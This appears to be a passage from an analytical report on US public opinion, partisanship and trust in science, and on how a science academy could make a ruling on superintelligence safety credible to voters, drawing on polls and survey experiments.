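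President Trump has given the clearest cue on the other side. He opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and The Pulse of NH reports that he called warnings about AI a "hoax". In late September 2026 he met technology executives at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and relies on companies' internal controls and outside auditors. A voter who follows Trump could conclude from it that the companies and these auditors are already the judges of AI.

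Democrats made the industry a target in the midterm campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on voters' unease about AI data centers. The industry's donors sharpened the contrast between the parties. Elon Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

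*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. (A super PAC is a political fund that can spend without limit but can't give money to candidates.) Afterward Greg Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, called for the House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

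The money did not divide neatly by party, though. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, spent more than $300,000 supporting Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary. A rival network with ties to the AI company Anthropic, which favors stricter rules, helped another Democrat. The industry has Democratic allies and Republican critics, and either group could make it harder for its party to present a unified message about a ruling.

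### How much did AI matter to voters?

The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own community. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes.

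These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can oppose a data center near her home and still choose her candidate because of prices or health care. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people also placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. AI therefore seems to have been a real grievance that seldom decided votes.

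These votes were not about superintelligence either. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults why they opposed data centers nearby. The most common reason was the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's opposition to data centers.

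Party cues can still form around a side issue. If voters come to see criticism of AI companies as a Democratic position because of electricity bills, they may see an academy's ruling that those companies must not build superintelligence the same way.

### Have voters begun to sort by party?

About a year before the 2026 midterm elections, Democrats and Republicans had hardly begun to divide over AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that almost the same share of each party called AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed more over federal funding for AI research, which Democrats were about 10 points more likely to support.

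Later polls give a mixed picture. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the spring and summer figures on regulation, and YouGov (2026) provides the early summer figures on the speed of AI development. The October figures on speed come from an Associated Press and NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

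| Date | Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
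| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
| October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63 | 47 | 16 |

Only Annenberg's question on regulation appears twice, and largely the same people answered it both times. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22, a change well within the margin of error of about 7. Both parties moved slightly toward wanting more regulation. Over the same months, opposition to a data center nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%. Republicans turned against data centers while their president supported them, so a leader's position does not always outweigh what people see or fear in their own town.

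Answers to the two questions on speed suggest a change after the summer. Democrats' answers were much the same in October as in early June, but the Republican share fell from 66% to about half, as one would expect if Republican voters had followed Trump when he resisted a slowdown. This is a single comparison between two pollsters who recruit and question people differently, so some of the 20-point increase in the gap between the parties could come from their methods. CBS also reported in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow party. A second poll by either firm on the same question would be much better evidence.

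No poll can show that a leader caused the change. An experiment could, if researchers described the same proposal to everyone and told a random half that Trump or a leading Democrat had endorsed it. None of these surveys did that. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants judged proposals with no politician's name attached, which may partly explain why ideology did not matter. Bolsen and Druckman's experiments on unfamiliar energy technologies come closest, but they tested the effect of claims that politics had tainted the science, not of endorsements by party leaders.

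For now, Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how worried to be about AI than about whether it should be under human control. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Party leaders also have less authority on AI than they usually do on other subjects. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better at handling it. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar distrust of both parties in an NBC News poll that spring.

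An academy could benefit from that distrust if it ruled while many voters still had no party position on AI to follow. But a small partisan gap can widen before a committee finishes its report, as the gap in confidence in scientists did during the pandemic.

### Two international panels

After a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report makes no policy recommendations. The United States took part in the first full edition, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second in February 2026.

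In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create its own 40-member scientific panel on AI. The following February, 117 countries voted to approve the members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. The panel hadn't published anything yet, so the administration was objecting to the panel itself, not to a finding.

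These cases resemble a ruling on superintelligence more than most of the climate disputes do, because Washington refused to recognize the judges. An American president could do the same to a foreign or international academy and lose almost no political support, since few voters would have heard of it. He would find it harder to refuse a report from the National Academies if Congress had asked for it by law.

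The refusals also go against a Bryson Gillette poll in which Americans put international scientific organizations first among possible judges. The respondents probably weren't thinking of the UN, though, and Bryson Gillette didn't ask them to choose between an international body's conclusion and the president's.

### When experts disagree in public

AI researchers have no equivalent of the 97% agreement that climate scientists could point to, and some of the most famous disagree about the greatest danger. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Statement, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The International AI Safety Report recorded the same division in 2025. Some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of advanced AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough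 to deserve attention.

A voter who hears that an academy has found a consensus, and then sees a prize-winning researcher deny it on television, may lower her estimate of how many scientists agree, which is the belief that consensus messages change most. If she already disliked the ruling, she may side with the researcher, as Kahan and colleagues would predict. She may also wonder whether the academy deliberately left the researcher off its committee. Agreement among AI researchers on any verdict may also be well below the 88% that failed to persuade people in the 27-country experiment.

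Disagreement among experts would hurt a "safe" ruling more than an "unsafe" one. Someone who wants proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence can support the prohibition even if experts disagree about the danger, because she already sees their disagreement as a sign that the proof is missing. To get her to accept a "safe" ruling, the academy would have to convince her that the dispute had ended, and a few well-known dissenters could prevent that for years.

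## What could make a ruling believed by more people?

An academy can decide who sits on its committee, how the committee words its doubts and what financial information it publishes. It can also ask politicians, foreign academies or ordinary citizens to vouch for the result. It can't stop a well-known researcher from contradicting it on television. Each of these measures has supporters, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

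| Proposed remedy | What the case for it rests on |
|---|---|
| Endorsement by leaders of the doubting party | Survey experiments, and a field trial that counted vaccinations |
| Stating uncertainty in numbers | Survey experiments, one of them on a live news site |
| Disclosing interests and funding | Polls on what people say they want, and survey experiments on openness in general |
| Putting critics on the committee | Survey experiments on related questions, and past cases |
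| A joint ruling by rival countries' academies | A precedent from 2005 |
| A citizens' assembly that questions the experts | Precedents on other subjects |

Only the first remedy has a test of what people did, as opposed to what they told a researcher.

### Endorsement from the doubting side

If party leaders can turn voters against a ruling, they might also be able to persuade voters to believe it. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, found that endorsements by Republican politicians made Republicans more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021), their co-author James Druckman said respondents followed the Republican cues "because they would do what they were told".

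Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, compared the two kinds of message among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched an expert present facts, and others watched Trump endorse the vaccine. When asked if they intended to get vaccinated, those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to say "yes" rather than "no". The change is smaller than it sounds because the 85% applies to the ratio of yeses to noes. If the control group had given 20 yeses for every 80 noes, the Trump group would have given 37 for every 80, raising the share of yeses from 20% to about 32%.

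Intentions are easier to change than behavior, so the best test is the one that counted vaccinations. In October 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, spent almost $100,000 on a YouTube advertisement made from Trump's remarks about the vaccine on Fox News. They showed it in counties chosen at random from areas where vaccination lagged, and it reached about 6 million people. They estimate that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county and about 104,000 in all, or fewer than 2 for every 100 people who saw it. The estimate is uncertain, because a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the advertisement had no effect.

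The advertisement seems to have worked better in counties where Trump's support was below the sample median of about 69%. That is odd if people simply obey their leader, but counties with less lopsided votes may have had more people still undecided.

An endorsement could help an academy, but it would need a different endorser for each verdict. Republicans who doubted an "unsafe" ruling would be most likely to listen to Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down. Steve Bannon and Ron DeSantis are more plausible endorsers but have smaller followings. A "safe" ruling would need support from critics of the industry such as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who want a permanent ban. The experiments show the effect of an endorsement, but getting one may be the harder part.

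Someone who accepts a ruling because her party's leader does has no reason to keep accepting it if he changes his mind. An academy would have a somewhat better chance of being believed if leaders of both parties asked for the study together and agreed on its question in advance, because a politician looks foolish rejecting the answer of a committee he requested. George W. Bush avoided that problem in 2001 by praising the committee without changing his policy.

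### Saying how sure the committee is

Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, one group read an official estimate, for example that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the estimate with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

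The vague sentence did more harm than the range, which did little. The table pools the four online experiments and shows each effect, in standard deviations, relative to people who read the estimate alone.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

One experiment used migration figures, a subject that divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than people who welcomed it, but a statement of uncertainty did not affect the two groups differently. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

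Later studies mostly support this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in a number but doesn't affect trust in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with no effect in either direction in 23 of the studies.

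These results should reassure an academy that wants to be candid, but they only partly apply to superintelligence. The ranges described quantities that statisticians had measured. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish that kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future, which they did not test, and the safety of a technology that nobody has built is largely a question about the future. A committee would have no survey from which to calculate a range. It could ask each member for a probability and report, say, that members put the chance of losing control at between 5% and 40%, but that range would mostly measure how much the members disagree.

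*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that admitting the limits of knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that experts disagreed made attitudes slightly less favorable, by 0.12. Both effects are small, but an academy that published its members' estimates would be both admitting the limits of knowledge and reporting disagreement.

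Admitting uncertainty may also affect each side differently. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, started from the idea that it reduces trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If so, a hedged "unsafe" ruling would disappoint supporters of a prohibition, who would expect a plain verdict.

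Precise wording is also harder to misuse. The vaccine committees' stock phrase, that evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a link, was easy for the CDC to reuse years later. A sentence saying that the committee had found one study and could not use it would have been harder to turn into a reason for alarm.

### Showing who paid

Lupia and colleagues report that 84% of Americans consider it important, when deciding whether to believe a finding, that the scientists disclose their funders, and 58% consider it very important. But disclosure doesn't always persuade people, because those who want to know who paid for a study may trust it less once they find out.

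This is a real danger, since almost half of Britons in the King's College survey thought scientists won't publish results their funders dislike. Disclosure helps an academy most when the facts it discloses are reassuring. An academy that disclosed a technology company's funding would be more honest than one that hid it, but probably not more widely believed than one that refused the money.

If an academy disclosed its committee members' interests, critics could still object to them but could not claim that anyone had hidden them. Critics of the National Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops complained that committee members had undisclosed ties to biotechnology companies. A ruling on superintelligence would have to list members' shareholdings, consulting fees, grants, and perhaps signatures on open letters, including the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

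Researchers are working on better evidence. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) is the preregistration for an American experiment that will compare 20 short texts or conversations with a control group. One text corrects mistaken beliefs about how much money climate science receives and where it comes from. The team will question people again about a week later to see whether the effects of the most effective messages last. The team had collected no data when it published the plan in April. The plan also cites studies in which open-science practices, such as sharing data, raised trust in scientists in general, although people tend to trust climate scientists less.

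Lupia and colleagues were members of the National Academies' Strategic Council for Research Excellence, Integrity, and Trust when they wrote their paper, but they spoke only for themselves. They advise scientists to define key terms precisely, acknowledge the limits of their data and methods, welcome criticism, and correct the record quickly when they find an error. They don't recommend simply trying to raise trust, because they think the public would be worse off if it trusted scientists uncritically.

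The advice is sensible, but it is based on polls and scientific norms, not on experiments that test how to regain people's trust. It is also hard to follow. Marcia McNutt, who co-chaired the Council and commented on drafts of the paper, later publicly defended the judges' climate chapter, months before the National Academies withdrew it.

### Seating the critics

A committee that includes known critics might persuade people who suspect the academy of choosing members to get a particular answer. A critic's signature carries extra weight because it goes against the critic's earlier statements. The evidence for this is indirect. The megastudy plan cites an experiment in which people credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument, but a two-sided text is much simpler than a committee whose members disagree.

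Having members who resemble the doubters may not be enough. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), the University of Amsterdam study of 7,800 Americans, tested five ways to raise conservatives' trust in scientists, and none worked. Some showed conservative scientists or explained how scientific results fitted conservative beliefs, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. A conservative committee member who had always agreed with the majority might add little. One who had changed his mind might do more, and the megastudy will test a message from a television meteorologist and a former Republican congressman who were both once climate skeptics.

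The 2001 climate committee included the skeptic Richard Lindzen, but one of George W. Bush's supporters still told people the opposite of what it had found. A critic's agreement can't make a ruling more believable to people who never learn what it said.

Mixed panels can also create doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose nine in ten AI researchers thought that nobody could yet control a superintelligence. A twelve-member committee with six people from each side would suggest to the public that experts were evenly split. If the seats matched the split in the field, the minority would get one, and opponents could call that member a token. If the committee left the critics out, its unanimous report would look like suppression to people who already distrust scientists.

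An academy could reduce this problem by seating several critics on the committee and polling researchers outside it. The report would then give the arguments on both sides in full, and the poll would show how many experts accept each one. If the poll showed that researchers were far more divided than the academy had hoped, the public ought to know.

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and decide in advance what each result would mean, so that neither side can easily explain away an unfavorable one. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, might agree on a test of whether human overseers can detect deception by an AI system that is better than they are at some task. But the test would have to use a system less capable than a superintelligence, and Bengio and LeCun might still disagree about whether the result would hold for a stronger one, which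 is much of what AI researchers already argue about. The method would narrow the dispute if each side named beforehand the evidence that would change its mind, and it would at least show whether anyone refused to do so.

### A ruling signed by rivals

In June 2005, shortly before a summit of the G8 group of large economies, the national academies of its eight members and of Brazil, China and India jointly stated that the science of climate change was clear enough to justify prompt action. The United States still stayed out of the Kyoto treaty. The statement showed that scientific bodies from rival countries can agree on a text, but governments were free to ignore it, as they would be with a ruling on superintelligence.

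The senator from the earlier example, who started at even odds and suspected the Chinese academy of leaning toward "unsafe", can show what a joint ruling would be worth. With the same figures as before, if the two academies judged independently and both said "unsafe", his estimate would be

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.92.

The National Academies alone would have brought him to 90%, so the Chinese signature adds only two points. An official in Beijing with the opposite suspicions would reach only 56% after an American ruling alone, but 92% after the joint ruling. The main benefit of a joint ruling is that each country hears the verdict from an academy it already trusts, at the same time as its rival does.

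The calculation assumes that the academies reached their conclusions separately, which is unlikely if their officers negotiated one text. A negotiated text would also probably contain only what the most reluctant government would accept. To preserve independence, each academy could write and seal its own report before anyone compared them. An American politician who disliked the verdict could still attack it for the Chinese signature, whatever the National Academies had found. On balance, the second signature might make voters like the senator less likely to believe the ruling.

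### Does better communication miss the problem?

Some critics think people distrust decisions they had no part in, and that clearer reports from scientists would not change this. A contributor to *Rebuilding Public Trust in Science* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2024) wrote that there is "very little 'public' in the nation's public policies" and doubted that recent proposals for dialogue with Americans would go far enough or work fast enough. The megastudy researchers, who are testing messages themselves, partly agree, writing that structural problems, such as the small number of scientists from some groups, are probably a major cause of distrust and have no easy fix.

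Several experiments support the critics. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) identified some persuasive strategies but found that short messages had limited power to increase Americans' support for climate action.

Raising trust may not be enough either. One experiment in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, with about 1,440 participants, made one group trust science more than another by 0.47 standard deviations. The paper found no evidence that this kind of change affects people's health intentions. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* similarly concludes that efforts to make health authorities seem more trustworthy have little or no effect on behavior, even when trust rises.

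But the way people see scientists does seem to affect what they believe about the climate. *Learning from and about scientists* reports a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans in which consensus messages worked partly by making climate scientists seem more credible, which accounted for up to about 40% of the messages' effect on belief. Two other messages about the scientists raised belief in climate change further. An academy's reputation can therefore help somewhat in getting people to accept a finding, but the experiments on trust and behavior suggest that reputation alone won't persuade them to support a law.

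### Citizens who question the experts

A citizens' assembly is one answer to the complaint that the public is left out. Organizers choose members at random, usually balancing the group by age, sex, region and similar traits. The members hear from experts and question them, often over several weekends, and then write recommendations. Cologna and colleagues advise scientists to avoid top-down communication and hold a genuine dialogue with the public, though they didn't propose assemblies. In their survey, 83% of people wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science.

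The best-known precedent is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 citizens spent months hearing evidence on abortion and recommended legalizing it. Voters agreed by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. The vote doesn't prove that the assembly persuaded anyone, since Irish opinion had been changing for years. Abortion was also mainly a moral and legal question, and the members could reach a view without deciding who was right in a scientific dispute.

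Superintelligence raises both kinds of question, and an assembly could take on the one a science academy is least fit to answer. An academy committee could report how likely the known safety methods are to fail, and the assembly could then judge whether that risk was acceptable. This division would also match the preference of most Republicans in Pew's survey, who want scientists to establish facts and leave the policy debate to others.

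An assembly would also include people who distrust scientists. Based on Pew's October 2025 figures, a random assembly of 100 Americans would have about 16 Republicans and perhaps five Democrats with little or no confidence in scientists. If most of them accepted the committee's findings after questioning its members, doubtful voters would have better evidence than any press release could give them. If they didn't, the academy would learn why before the issue reached Congress.

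The weakness is that only 100 of about 260 million adults would hear the evidence. Other voters would have to trust the assembly instead of the academy, and opponents could claim that the organizers had chosen witnesses to get the answer they wanted. Choosing witnesses would be as sensitive as choosing committee members, with the same risk of giving a fringe view equal weight.

### The cost in time

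An academy can quickly state a range or publish a list of interests, but seating critics, negotiating with foreign academies and running an assembly can take months or years. The National Academies' 2025 greenhouse gas review took six weeks, while their panel on extreme weather took more than two years. A committee split between opposing camps would probably take at least that long.

If opinion on AI split along party lines as quickly as confidence in scientists did during the pandemic, an academy that spent two years making its committee acceptable to both parties could publish after the public had taken sides. It could save some of that time by recruiting critics, agreeing on disclosure rules and approaching foreign academies before any government asked for a ruling.
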